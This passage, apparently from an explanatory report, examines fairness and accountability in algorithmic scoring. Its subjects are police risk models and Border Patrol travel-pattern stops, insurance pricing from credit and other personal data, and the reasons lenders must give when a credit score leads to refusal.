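The figures are open to doubt, though. The force also publishes the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four kinds of correct and incorrect prediction. It cannot exceed the square root of precision times recall, which is 0.51 for this model, yet the force reports 0.71. Either one of the numbers is wrong or they come from different tests. The same table gives a precision of 98.5% and a recall of 99.6% for a model of violent reoffending by adults. Human behaviour is rarely so predictable, and near-perfect results often arise because the inputs include information about the outcome. The force told the journalists that it was looking for an independent party to review its models.

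The meaning of the scores is also unclear. The force describes the Offender model as "Risk of reoffending", but Avon and Somerset Police's *Data science* states that none of the force's analytics assess how likely a person is to commit a crime. The two statements are consistent only if the score ranks people without estimating a probability. In that case nobody can check its calibration, and an officer who sees a score of 80 out of 100 may easily mistake it for an 80% risk.

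The force and Bristol City Council ran two models to identify children at risk of sexual or criminal exploitation. The council stopped using them in 2023 after staff lost confidence in them. When the non-profit Social Finance tried to test the models, it could not find the source code or a list of the variables. Neither the council nor the force could produce any record of the decision to stop using them.

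John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol, suspected that the app contained his details. He had an assault conviction for striking an officer, apparently by accident, at a protest in 2017. He asked the force about his data in early 2024, but it refused to tell him. After he hired solicitors, it confirmed that he was on the app, and in 2025 it told him that he had no score because nobody had linked him to an offence in the previous two years. He still does not know what else it holds about him. Liberty, the parent organisation of Liberty Investigates, supports his planned legal challenge, but the main facts come from the force's own replies.

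It took Pegram over a year to learn that he had no score to contest. Someone with a high score would presumably find it just as hard to discover that the score was based on another man's arrest.

### Stops prompted by journeys and bank records

In the United States, drivers have been searched because of their travel patterns. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes a federal network of cameras that records number plates far inside the country. An algorithm flags unusual routes or quick trips to the border region, and agents may ask local police to stop the car. The Associated Press, which investigated the network, could not determine how the algorithm defines an unusual route.

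In 2022 Texas sheriff's deputies stopped Alek Schott after federal agents saw that he had driven from Houston to a town about 80 miles from the border, stayed overnight and driven back. He had gone there for a business meeting. The deputies kept him at the roadside for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. In February 2025 an officer stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, a driver for a small haulage company, for driving at 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. Border Patrol had requested the stop. The officer found no contraband but arrested him over the cash he was carrying, which his employer said came from customers. Prosecutors never charged him, and the company spent about $20,000 on lawyers.

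Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over because AI algorithms deem their driving patterns* summarises an October 2026 report by the American Civil Liberties Union that lists several more such stops, including that of a woman on a long road trip. Border Patrol also has units that analyse people's finances, according to 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits*. In the case of a driver named Kyle Olson, an analyst reported "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity", according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, and also looked at his previous arrest. The local police who stopped Olson said that something was obstructing his number plate, The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data* reports.

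These patterns at least concern a crime that may be in progress, unlike a forecast for the coming year. American courts also allow police to base suspicion on facts that look innocent. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld the stop of an air passenger who had paid $2,100 in cash, flown from Honolulu to Miami for a 48-hour stay and checked no luggage. The agents could state these facts, and the judges could decide how suspicious the facts were.

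Border Patrol and local officers have often hidden the facts instead. Agents call these stops "whisper" or "wall" stops because the local officer finds a traffic violation and leaves the tip out of his account. The deputy who stopped Schott testified that his reports use the phrase "subsequent to prior knowledge". Former officials told Tau and Burke that Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing where its cameras were and how it used them.

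The practice relies on *Whren v. United States* (1996), in which the Supreme Court held that a real traffic violation justifies a stop whatever the officer's motive. But *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015) bars an officer who has dealt with the violation from prolonging the stop without reasonable suspicion of another offence. The travel pattern may then be the only ground for keeping the driver there, and a judge who does not know about it cannot assess it.

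Concealment also makes it hard to find out how often the flags are right. One former agent claimed that, once he had learned which patterns to look for, 85% of the stops he prompted found contraband. Another former official knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. The deputy in Schott's case said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", which Schott's lawyers take to mean that most searches find nothing. The agency says that law and a strict policy framework govern its use of plate readers, and that it cannot discuss operations for national security reasons. It could still publish the number of stops and seizures without revealing where its cameras are.

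Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, warns that computer output is replacing evidence as the basis for police action. A former Border Patrol official saw less of a change, comparing the camera system to the hunches that agents have always formed about smugglers' routes. The comparison is fair for a single stop. But the cameras cover millions of drivers, far more than an agent watching one road, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many searches.

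### Why equal calibration produces unequal errors

Avon and Somerset Police checked for bias by comparing the average scores of white people and people of colour, and found no significant difference. Eticas objected that this does not test for discrimination. A proper test would measure whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in each group, and how often the model is wrong about each. A score generally cannot give two groups equal results on both measures.

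Suppose a model gives everyone a risk of either 60% or 20%, and the police flag those at 60%. The model is calibrated for two groups of 1,000 people that have different rates of recorded reoffending.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk (flagged) | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| People with a 20% risk (not flagged) | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, reoffend | 100 | 160 |
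| Overall reoffending rate | 40% | 28% |
| False positive rate | 200/600 = 33% | 80/720 = 11% |
| Reoffenders missed | 100/400 = 25% | 160/280 = 57% |

A flagged person in either group has a 60% risk of reoffending, but people who will not reoffend are three times as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B.

Changing the threshold for one group does not solve the problem. The police could lower Group A's false positive rate to 11% by flagging only 167 of its 500 high-risk members, chosen at random. They would then miss 75% of the reoffenders in Group A, compared with 57% in Group B, and would not flag 333 people with the same risk as everyone flagged in Group B.

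Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a general version of this result in 2016. Let p be a group's reoffending rate, x the average score of those who reoffend and y the average score of those who do not. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score equals its reoffending rate:

px + (1 − p)y = p

Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). If x and y are the same for two groups, the right-hand side is the same, so p must be too. The only exception is a perfect model, with x = 1 and y = 0, for which the original equation holds whatever p is. Alexandra Chouldechova reached a similar conclusion in 2017 for flags instead of average scores. She showed that

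false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

Two groups with equal precision and recall but different values of p must therefore have different false positive rates, unless precision is 100%.

The result explains a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica found in 2016 that among those who did not reoffend, the tool had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of White defendants. The company behind the tool replied that the same score meant roughly the same risk for both groups. Both claims could be true, because the two groups' recorded reoffending rates differed.

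If one group's recorded offending rate is higher only because police patrol its streets more, better data could remove the difference. If the true rates differ, the police have to choose which inequality to accept. For a search, the false positive rate seems more important, since it measures how often innocent people in each group are flagged.

### Scores that lead to help

The best argument for scoring individuals is that it can identify people who need protection. A small number of people suffer or commit a large share of serious violence, and police and social services cannot visit everyone. Offering help to 426 people to reach three who would otherwise be killed may be well worth doing, even though searching them for the same reason would not be.

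Avon and Somerset Police say that their tools let them support vulnerable people early, and that an officer always makes the final decision. In Chicago, Christopher Mallette of the Violence Reduction Strategy group said that officers wanted to show people "the carrot and the stick", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The county sheriff also used the risk scores for a voluntary programme that taught people in custody to manage anger and resolve conflicts.

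Upturn (2017) pointed out that Chicago's score did not distinguish likely victims from likely attackers. The same officers offered help and made threats, so a frightened man has good reason to refuse help from someone who may later use his score to charge him more severely.

Bristol's experience suggests that sharing information may help more than calculating risk scores. Gary Davies, who led the project, wanted social workers to see when a child who was missing school had also just witnessed domestic abuse. The Social Finance review found the shared database useful to child protection staff, but called the risk scores its "weakest element". At first the scores mostly identified children social workers already knew. The force then stopped using the council's data so that it could score children across its whole area, and staff noticed that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring lower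 than burglars. A false negative can be the worse error here, because a child the model misses may get no visit.

### The European ban and the word "solely"

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime solely by profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. According to the Act's preamble, the ban follows from the presumption of innocence, and police should judge people on what they have done, not on predictions from facts such as nationality, debts or type of car.

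An exception covers systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a criminal activity, if objective and verifiable facts directly linked to that activity already support the assessment. Detectives with a witness and a fingerprint may therefore use software to help evaluate a suspect, but they may not start with the software and then look for a crime. Like Thomson's answer to the gatecrasher case, the exception requires a link between the evidence and a particular act.

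"Solely" in Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act concerns the information behind the risk assessment, whereas in Article 22 of the GDPR it concerns whether a person took a real part in the decision. An officer who approves every score adds no facts, so his approval does not obviously make a banned system lawful. But the Act does not specify how much other information is enough, and a police force might argue that a single intelligence report takes its system outside the ban.

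The ban would also not cover some of the systems described above, even if they operated in Europe. Chicago's first model predicted who would be killed, but the article covers only the risk of offending. It generally does not cover forecasts for places either. A program that flags overnight trips to the border looks more like banned profiling, although a simple rule written by agents might not count as AI under the Act. A system that predicts reoffending from more than profiling is lawful but falls under the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which have been postponed.

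## Insurance prices set from personal data

Insurers use personal data to estimate what each customer will cost them, and charge accordingly. Car insurance is the most disputed case, partly because almost every American state makes drivers buy it. An insurer typically starts from a base rate and multiplies it by a factor for each characteristic of the driver, the car and the address, so two factors of 1.7 together multiply the price by about 2.9. *Auto Insurance Rates* (2026), a study for the Illinois Secretary of State, collects these factors from insurers' public filings. On average, drivers in their early eighties pay about 1.7 times as much for injury liability cover as drivers in their late fifties.

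### Three standards for a fair premium

One standard for fair pricing, which actuaries call actuarial fairness, is that the premium should equal the customer's expected cost plus a share of the insurer's expenses. A driver with a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss would pay $100 before expenses. A rival standard is that people should share risk, so that everyone pays the same for the same cover. A third is that people should pay more only for what they can control, such as speeding.

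All insurance shares the cost of bad luck, since drivers who don't crash pay for those who do. The standards differ on whether prices should reflect differences that an insurer can predict. An 80-year-old is likely to cost more to insure than a 55-year-old, so she pays more under the cost standard. She does not pay more under risk sharing, nor does she under the control standard, since she cannot stop ageing. A man who chooses to drive 100 miles a day pays more under the cost and control standards, while under risk sharing other policyholders pay part of the extra cost of insuring him. Risk sharing therefore looks weakest where a higher price would change what people do.

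However, control is hard to define. A driver in an expensive district could move, and one with debts could repay them, but *Auto Insurance Rates* argues that it is unreasonable to expect either for the sake of cheaper car insurance.

A less obvious problem with the cost standard is that a driver has no single expected cost. An insurer that knows her age and car may predict $900, and one that also knows her credit history may predict $1,200. Both predictions can be right on average for the people who receive them. An insurer that says it charges her "true" cost is charging the average cost of some group, and somebody has to choose the facts that define that group.

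### Adverse selection

The main argument for the cost standard is adverse selection, which occurs when customers know more about their own risk than the insurer does and buy cover accordingly. Suppose 100 careful drivers cost an insurer 600 a year each and 100 careless drivers cost it 1,000 each. An insurer that cannot tell them apart must charge everyone 800 to break even. If the careful drivers will pay at most 700, they leave, and the price rises to 1,000. Charging everyone the same price therefore leaves the careful drivers uninsured, although they would have paid more than they cost, and the careless drivers still pay what they would have paid under the cost standard.

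If the careful drivers are willing to pay 850, they stay and the sharing works. A legal duty to insure also keeps them in the pool, though they may still drop optional cover for damage to their own cars. And a driver who does not know that his credit history predicts claims cannot use it to decide how much insurance to buy.

Competition also pushes insurers to use personal data. If one insurer learns to identify careful drivers and offers them a price of 650, its rivals are left with the careless drivers and lose money charging 800. They must then use the same information or raise their prices. This gives a single insurer a good reason to adopt a new predictor, but it is a weak objection to a law that bans all insurers from using it.

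Charging high-risk drivers the full cost of insuring them may also lead some to drive without insurance. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, looked for this effect in *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a report to Congress. It found that between 1996 and 2003, claims involving uninsured drivers rose relative to other injury claims in states that allowed insurers to use credit scores, and fell slightly in states that did not. The FTC advised caution because the second group had only four states and most of the change came before the scores had affected most drivers' premiums.

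### Credit history as a predictor of claims

A credit-based insurance score summarises a person's late payments, use of credit limits, recent applications for credit and length of credit history. It resembles a lender's score, but insurers use it to predict claims instead of repayment. By 2007 all the major American car insurers used these scores.

The FTC tested the scores on policies that five insurers had in force in 2000 and 2001. For damage to other people's property, the 10% of drivers with the lowest scores cost insurers nearly twice as much as the 10% with the highest. They still cost 1.7 times as much after the FTC adjusted for age, driving history and other standard factors. The difference came mainly from the number of claims, since the average size of a claim hardly varied with the score.

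Insurers can infer much less from the score about any one driver. Even drivers in the lowest-scoring tenth made only 12 collision claims a year per 100 cars. The FTC also estimated that adding the score to the other factors would lower the predicted cost for 59% of customers, typically by 13%, and raise it for 41%, typically by 16%.

These data are 25 years old, but credit still has a large effect on prices. NerdWallet, a personal-finance website, estimated median premiums for full cover in January 2026.

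| | Clean record | One at-fault crash |
|---|---|---|
| Good credit | $2,359 | $3,503 |
| Poor credit | $3,944 | $5,584 |

A driver with poor credit who had never caused a crash would pay $441 more than a driver with good credit who had caused one. This figure comes from applying insurers' formulas to a hypothetical 35-year-old with a Toyota Camry, so it is not what real drivers paid. *Auto Insurance Rates* examined six insurers in Illinois and found that customers in the worst credit category paid between 1.31 and 2.77 times as much as those in the best, depending on the insurer and the type of cover.

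The comparison with the crash may be consistent with the cost standard, even though it looks perverse. A single crash can be bad luck, and a long record of missed payments might predict future claims better. Up-to-date claims data would settle the point, but the prices alone cannot.

Nobody has established why credit predicts claims. People who are careful with money may also be careful drivers. Money worries may distract a driver, or lead him to claim for a dent that a richer driver would pay to repair. People with low scores may also share cars and so drive each one further, or spend less on maintenance. The FTC could test only the maintenance explanation, which implies that the score should matter much less for new cars. Among owners of the oldest cars, the lowest-scoring drivers cost 1.81 times as much as the highest-scoring. The ratio was still 1.68 among owners of the newest cars, so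 maintenance explains little of the relationship.

Under the cost standard, it doesn't matter which of these explanations is true, since a claim costs the insurer the same whatever the reason for it. The reason matters a lot under the control standard, because someone who claims for a dent because he needs the money is not driving any worse than his richer neighbour.

### Whether prediction is enough

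The sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied how American policymakers responded to these scores in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019). She argues that a correlation is not enough to make a price legitimate, because people also want an acceptable explanation of why the data predict claims, so that they can judge whether the customer deserves to pay more. According to a summary in The Society Pages, policymakers objected when the scores conflicted with their ideas of good and bad behaviour, not because they found the scores mysterious. Some wanted exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse or child, which can ruin a person's credit through no fault of their own.

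Kiviat's later survey suggests that the public thinks similarly. *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (2021) found that Americans draw strong moral distinctions between kinds of data, even when told that the data predict claims.

Insurers reply that the scores make prices more accurate, and that without them careful drivers would subsidise riskier ones. Norman Niami of the American Academy of Actuaries told NerdWallet that credit information helps to predict claims and costs. This is a good answer to the charge that the scores are arbitrary, but Kiviat accepts that they predict claims and asks what, beyond prediction, would justify the price.

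Demanding a causal explanation has its own weakness, because a familiar explanation can be false and a correlation can be real even when no one can explain it. American insurance regulators have proposed that each pricing factor should have a "rational explanation", meaning a plausible account that a layperson can follow, without strict proof of cause. An insurer could say that prudent people pay their bills and brake early, and a critic could call that speculation. A regulator could not use the test to decide who was right. Evidence about how people with different scores drive would be more useful.

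### Direct discrimination, proxies and disparate impact

An insurer that charges people more because of their race or another protected trait discriminates directly. In proxy discrimination, the insurer uses a permitted variable, such as an address, as a stand-in for the trait. A rule has a disparate impact if it does not mention the trait but burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification.

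A small example shows how removing the trait from a model can create proxy discrimination. Suppose that members of Group 1 cost 600 a year and members of Group 2 cost 1,000. The groups are the same size, and so are two districts. District A is 80% Group 1 and District B is 80% Group 2. Location itself has no effect on cost. A model that knows the district but not the group learns the average cost in each place:

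District A: 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 680

District B: 0.2 × 600 + 0.8 × 1,000 = 920

The model was built without data on anyone's group, yet its price is higher in District B only because more members of Group 2 live there. To remove this effect, the insurer can average the two groups' costs, weighting each by the group's share of the whole population, which gives 0.5 × 600 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 800 in both districts.

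| | Expected cost | Price without group data | Corrected price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, District A | 600 | 680 | 800 |
| Group 1, District B | 600 | 920 | 800 |
| Group 2, District A | 1,000 | 680 | 800 |
| Group 2, District B | 1,000 | 920 | 800 |

In general, let x be the permitted facts about a customer, d the customer's group and μ(x, d) the expected cost given both. The two prices are

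price without group data = Σ μ(x, d) P(d | x)

corrected price = Σ μ(x, d) P(d)

where each sum runs over the groups. P(d | x) is the share of group d among customers with the facts x, and P(d) is its share of all customers. Replacing the first with the second stops the insurer from using x to guess the group. The method comes from Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich (2022), whom Miao and Pesenti credit in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing* (2026) with the first mathematical definition of direct and indirect discrimination.

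The correction keeps any real effect of location. If bad roads in District B added 100 to everyone's cost there, the corrected prices would be 800 and 900. Group 2 would then pay 880 on average and Group 1 would pay 820, because more of Group 2 live near the bad roads. This gap is a disparate impact unless the cost of bad roads sufficiently justifies it.

The correction can make prices much less accurate. In the original example, the price without group data is wrong by 80 for four-fifths of customers and by 320 for the rest, or 128 on average. The corrected price is wrong by 200 for everyone. A rival that is still allowed to charge 680 in District A will attract the customers there, and an insurer that charges 800 will be left with those in District B, losing 120 on each. The correction therefore has to apply to every insurer. UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* describes economic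 modelling by Fei Huang, an actuarial researcher, who found that a fall of less than 1% in accuracy could reduce an insurer's profit by 3% to over 4%.

Calculating μ(x, d) is also difficult in practice, because the insurer needs to know which group at least some customers belong to, and it usually does not collect this information.

### Race and car insurance premiums

The FTC's report tested how far credit scores affect predicted insurance costs by acting as a proxy for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. Adding the score to the other factors raised predicted costs by 10% for Black customers and 4.2% for Hispanic customers, and lowered them by 1.6% for non-Hispanic white customers and 4.9% for Asian customers. To remove the proxy effect, the FTC then included race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income in the model. The increases fell only to 8.9% for Black customers and 3.5% for Hispanic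 customers, so the proxy effect accounted for about one percentage point of the increase for Black customers.

The agency tried and failed to build a score that predicted claims equally well with smaller racial differences. Consumer and civil rights groups called the report "biased insurance industry propaganda" and asked Congress to ban the scores, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer and Civil Rights Groups Reject Federal Report on Insurance Credit Scoring* (2007). The small proxy effect does not resolve their concern, because the remaining 8.9% might still justify a ban if one rejects the cost standard.

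More recent evidence comes from Washington, DC, where the insurance regulator, DISB, collected data from car insurers for 2019 to 2021. DISB's *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* (November 2024) covers policies with one driver and one car. Insurers do not record race, so the analysts inferred it from names and addresses. White drivers paid an average of $705 a year and Black drivers $1,031. Adjusting for age, driving record, type of cover and several other factors reduced the $326 gap only to $271, but the analysts had no data on credit scores or the value of the cars.

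But in the part of the data where the analysts could compare premiums with losses, Black drivers paid 1.44 times as much as white drivers and had losses 2.38 times as high. Insurers paid out 60 cents of each premium dollar for Black drivers and 36 cents for white drivers. The fixed cost of running a policy does not explain this difference, because premiums exceeded losses by less for Black drivers ($413) than for white drivers ($453). By the cost standard, Black drivers as a group were not overcharged compared with white drivers.

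The insurers' trade association NAMIC (2024) called the method flawed and said the study did not support the idea of unfair discrimination. NAMIC is right about the group averages, but they are a weak justification for charging more to a Black driver who never makes a claim but rents her home, since she did not cause the losses of other drivers in her group.

High losses among Black drivers may reflect differences in wealth rather than worse driving. DISB points out that wealthier drivers are more likely to have safe parking and good roads, and can pay for small repairs without filing a claim. It suggests subsidies or tax credits as one remedy. These would let premiums follow costs while taxpayers, instead of other drivers, shared the burden.

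### Tests that miss a proxy

Regulators can test whether a variable is a proxy for race, as the FTC did, by adding race to a model and measuring how much the variable's effect changes. They also need to know whether the change could be due to chance. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, argue that the usual way of calculating this is wrong.

The data are quotes from 34 Illinois insurers for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit, at addresses in 923 zip codes. The first model predicts each insurer's quotes from the average insurance losses in the area and whether the area is in Chicago. The second adds whether most residents are non-white. If the coefficient on losses changes, losses were partly a proxy for race in the first model.

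Call the two estimates of the coefficient a and b. The usual formula treats them as independent and gives the variance of their difference as Var(a) + Var(b). But they come from the same prices, so they tend to be too high or too low together. The correct formula is

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b)

If two estimates each have a standard error of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, the usual formula gives a standard error of √2, or 1.41, for their difference. The correct formula gives √0.02, or 0.14. A change of 0.5 therefore looks like chance under the usual formula but is clearly significant under the correct one.

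For the Illinois insurers, the correction reduced the standard error by 92% on average. The number of insurers with a statistically significant proxy effect rose from none to all 34. In 16 cases the coefficient also changed by more than 10%, the researchers' threshold for a change that mattered. A second test compared premiums between areas with similar losses. All 34 insurers failed it with or without the correction, because they charged between $34 and $158 a year more in mainly non-white areas.

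The data describe neighbourhoods, not people, and leave out many legitimate pricing factors. Huang and Hooker present the results to illustrate their method and draw no conclusion about any insurer. The results also depend heavily on the 10% minimum. The largest change was 22.2%, so a regulator who set the minimum at 25% would have flagged nobody, even with the correct formula.

Huang and Hooker would also put the burden of proof on the insurer. Under an ordinary test, an insurer passes unless the data show a price difference, so a real difference can go undetected in a small sample. They propose that an insurer pass only if the data show that the price gap is within a stated tolerance, such as 5%.

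Errors in inferred race can also distort the measured price gap between groups. Suppose two groups actually pay averages of 700 and 1,000, but 10% of the people assigned to each belong to the other. The measured averages are then 730 and 970, and the gap shrinks from 300 to 240. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found that the errors can also exaggerate the gap, because they are related to where people live and how wealthy the area is. DISB's figures for Washington could therefore be too low or too high.

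### Colorado's rules

Colorado is trying to turn such tests into regulation. A 2021 state law forbids insurers to use algorithms, predictive models or outside consumer data, such as credit scores or purchasing habits, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability or other protected traits. A worse outcome for one group breaks the law only if it is larger than its relationship to losses and costs reasonably justifies. The law is therefore closer to the cost standard than to risk sharing.

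Since November 2023, Colorado has required life insurers to inventory and supervise the outside data and models they use, and to document how they check for unfair discrimination. The state extended these duties to car and health insurers in October 2025.

A separate Colorado draft from 2023 sets out a statistical test for life insurers. Insurers would infer applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approvals and premiums across races after controlling for accepted risk factors. If the gap were large enough (5% for premiums), they would have to test whether particular outside variables were acting as proxies for race. Xin and colleagues still described the test as a draft in 2026. Huang told a workshop that the Colorado and New York drafts do not specify which idea of fairness their tests are meant to enforce. An insurer could pass the proxy test but fail the premium comparison,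 so Colorado would have to specify which result counts.

### Charging people who are unlikely to leave

Unlike the prices discussed so far, which depend on what customers are likely to cost, price optimisation depends on what they are likely to accept. Suppose two drivers are each expected to cost the insurer 600. It offers one driver 650 because she compares quotes every year, but charges the other 800 because he has renewed without question for ten years. The extra 150 has nothing to do with his risk, and is as clearly unjustified under the cost standard as it is under risk sharing.

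Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that about six million home and motor customers were paying high margins in 2018. They would have saved £1.2 billion if they had paid the average for their risk. Since January 2022, home and motor insurers there have not been allowed to charge renewing customers more than they would charge them as new customers through the same sales channel. Several American states restrict price optimisation more broadly.

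Such a ban also raises prices for some customers. If the insurer in the example now charges both drivers 725, the one who shops around pays 75 more. In Huang's modelling, whether these bans help customers overall depends on the market. She also found that insurers cannot make both premiums and profit margins equal between groups with different costs. With costs of 600 and 1,000, a common premium of 800 means a profit of 200 on one group and a loss of 200 on the other, while an equal margin of 50 means premiums of 650 and 1,050.

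Regulators should test the price that customers are offered. Even if a model of claims contains no proxy, a later program that estimates who will tolerate a price increase can introduce one.

### Prices based on how people drive

Telematics pricing uses data that a phone or a device in the car records, such as mileage, speed, braking and time of day. It meets the cost and control standards better than credit history does, because the link between braking and crashes is easy to see and a driver can lower her premium by braking more gently.

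Robert Gordon of an insurers' trade association told Congress in 2023 that studies link credit scores directly to hard braking and hard acceleration. If he is right, there is a better causal explanation for the link between credit scores and risk than critics suppose. But an insurer that can measure braking would have less reason to use credit scores as a substitute.

The device still records some things that drivers cannot control. A night-shift nurse has to commute at night, and a courier in a crowded city has to brake more often than a commuter on an empty road. DISB warns that telematics could make racial differences worse and wants standards for cases where telematics results are correlated with race.

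The driver also has to accept being monitored. Careful drivers gain the most from the discount, so they tend to join first. Those who refuse are then riskier on average, which gives the insurer a reason to raise their price. A careful driver who refuses because she values her privacy will therefore pay more each year, even though the discount may look voluntary.

Some drivers did not know they were sharing data. In January 2025 the FTC accused General Motors of collecting drivers' locations and driving behaviour without proper consent and selling the information to reporting agencies that supplied insurers. The company agreed to stop supplying such agencies for five years. Drivers who did not know they were being monitored were exposed to its disadvantages without the chance to get a better price by changing how they drove.

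### Screening claims for fraud

Personal data can also affect how an insurer treats customers after a loss. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in a federal court in Illinois in December 2022, Black homeowners allege that the company's fraud-screening software causes their claims to be scrutinised more than those of white homeowners. They complain mainly of delay and extra paperwork. Their evidence includes a survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest, in which Black respondents were 39% more likely to report having to submit extra paperwork. State Farm denies discriminating.

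In September 2023 the court let a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act proceed and dismissed the other claims. Like the early ruling in the UnitedHealth case, this ruling did not decide what the software does. The case then moved to the exchange of evidence.

The survey cannot show whether the software caused the difference, since staff or the type of damage might have caused it. State Farm's records could, because they would show whether similar claims from Black and white customers received different fraud scores, and how many of the flagged claims in each group turned out to be fraudulent. If the software flagged 10% of honest Black claimants and 5% of honest white claimants, honest Black customers would face twice the risk of delay, even if no one at the company had entered a customer's race.

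## Credit scores, reasons for refusal and the means to contest them

Lending law goes further than most areas of law in requiring lenders to tell people why a score counted against them. To act on a refusal, an applicant must know that a lender made a decision about her and understand why. She must also be able to correct wrong data, change the result by changing her circumstances and, if the decision is still wrong, reach somebody who can reverse it. Together these conditions give her recourse, the practical ability to change an unfavourable decision.

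In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a lender to tell an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. But someone who asks for $10,000 and accepts an offer of $4,000 generally has no right under the Act to a statement of reasons, even though a score may be why the lender offered $6,000 less.

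### Points and odds

Many lenders use a scorecard, which turns a logistic regression into a sum of points. An applicant gets points for each fact in her file, such as her income or a missed payment, and the total is her score. The points represent the logarithm of the odds of repayment, meaning the chance that she repays divided by the chance that she defaults. If a score of 600 means odds of 50 to 1, and every 20 points doubles the odds, then

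score = 600 + 20 × log₂(odds/50)

A score of 580 means odds of 25 to 1, or one default among 26 borrowers, and 620 means 100 to 1. Because the scale is logarithmic, adding points multiplies the odds, so 20 points double them whether they come from income or from payment history. The lender in the earlier example, which refused anyone with a risk above 10%, needs odds of at least 9 to 1, so its cut-off on this scale is 551.

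### The reasons in a refusal notice

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who scores 531, which implies a risk of about 18%. Under Regulation B she can learn the specific principal reasons, and the lender may not simply reply that her score was too low. The official commentary on the regulation describes two ways to find the reasons. The lender can identify the factors on which her points fall furthest below the average for applicants at or just above the cut-off, or those on which they fall furthest below the average for all applicants.

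| Factor | Her file | Her points | Average just above the cut-off | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of oldest account | 2 years | 98 | 112 | 118 |
| Share of card limit in use | 85% | 96 | 106 | 121 |
| Missed payments in two years | 1 | 104 | 108 | 114 |
| Annual income | $30,000 | 118 | 115 | 120 |
| Time at address | 3 years | 115 | 112 | 113 |
| Total | | 531 | 553 | 586 |

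The first method ranks her short credit history as the main reason, at 14 points below average, followed by her card use, at 10 points below. The second ranks card use first, at 25 points below, and credit history second, at 20. The order hardly matters if the notice lists both, but it could matter on a scorecard with 20 factors, because the commentary advises against giving more than four reasons. The lender also need not explain how a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

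A lender that used a credit report must name the agency that supplied it, and the applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. In a 2012 study of 1,001 consumers, the FTC found that about one in five had an error that an agency corrected after a dispute. For about one in twenty consumers, the correction was large enough to move them into a better risk category. A correction does not always change the decision, however. If the missed payment in the example belonged to another customer, removing it might raise the applicant's score by 12 points to 543, and the lender would still refuse her.

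### When the inputs interact

On a scorecard, the points for one factor do not depend on the others, so the lender can compare them one at a time. In a gradient-boosting model, the effect of high card use may depend on how long the applicant has had credit. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, report that lenders typically choose which reasons to give with methods such as LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complex one for applicants similar to the one refused. SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value from game theory, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each changes the prediction.

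The table gives the risk of default that two imaginary models predict.

| | Neither problem | High card use only | Short history only | Both problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 7% | 7% | 18% |
| Model B | 5% | 18% | 18% | 18% |

For an applicant with both problems, the method divides 13 percentage points between them. In Model A, whichever problem is counted first adds 2 points and the other adds 11, so each averages 6.5. In Model B, the first adds 13 and the other adds nothing, so each also averages 6.5. The lender would therefore give the same two reasons with the same weights. But the applicant could get below the 10% cut-off by paying down her card under Model A, while doing so under Model B would make no difference.

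Cheon and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME explanations on three public credit data sets. They generated four reasons for each refused applicant, then checked whether a feasible change to any one of those factors alone would have won approval. For a logistic regression on home-equity loans, 77% of the SHAP explanations and 93% of the LIME explanations contained no such factor. Across the three data sets, using logistic regression or gradient boosting, the SHAP explanations contained no such factor for between 43% and 100% of refused applicants.

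Interactions between variables cannot be the whole cause, since a plain logistic regression has none. Some reasons concern things that nobody can change, such as age, and others affect the score too little for an applicant to reach the cut-off by changing them alone. In the home-equity data, 22% of the people refused by the logistic regression had no route to approval, and another 37% would have had to change at least two things at once. With gradient boosting, 53% of those refused had no route to approval.

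The more flexible model also produced absurd requirements. One applicant, who was using 99% of her available credit, would have won approval if she had cut this to 66%, but not if she had cut it to 55%. Another, with a monthly income of 4,100, would have had to earn at least 581 less to win approval through a change in income alone. A refusal notice that listed only "income" would not reveal this. These were experimental models, and a lender can prevent the second absurdity by constraining its model so that extra income never lowers a score.

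### Advice that an applicant can use

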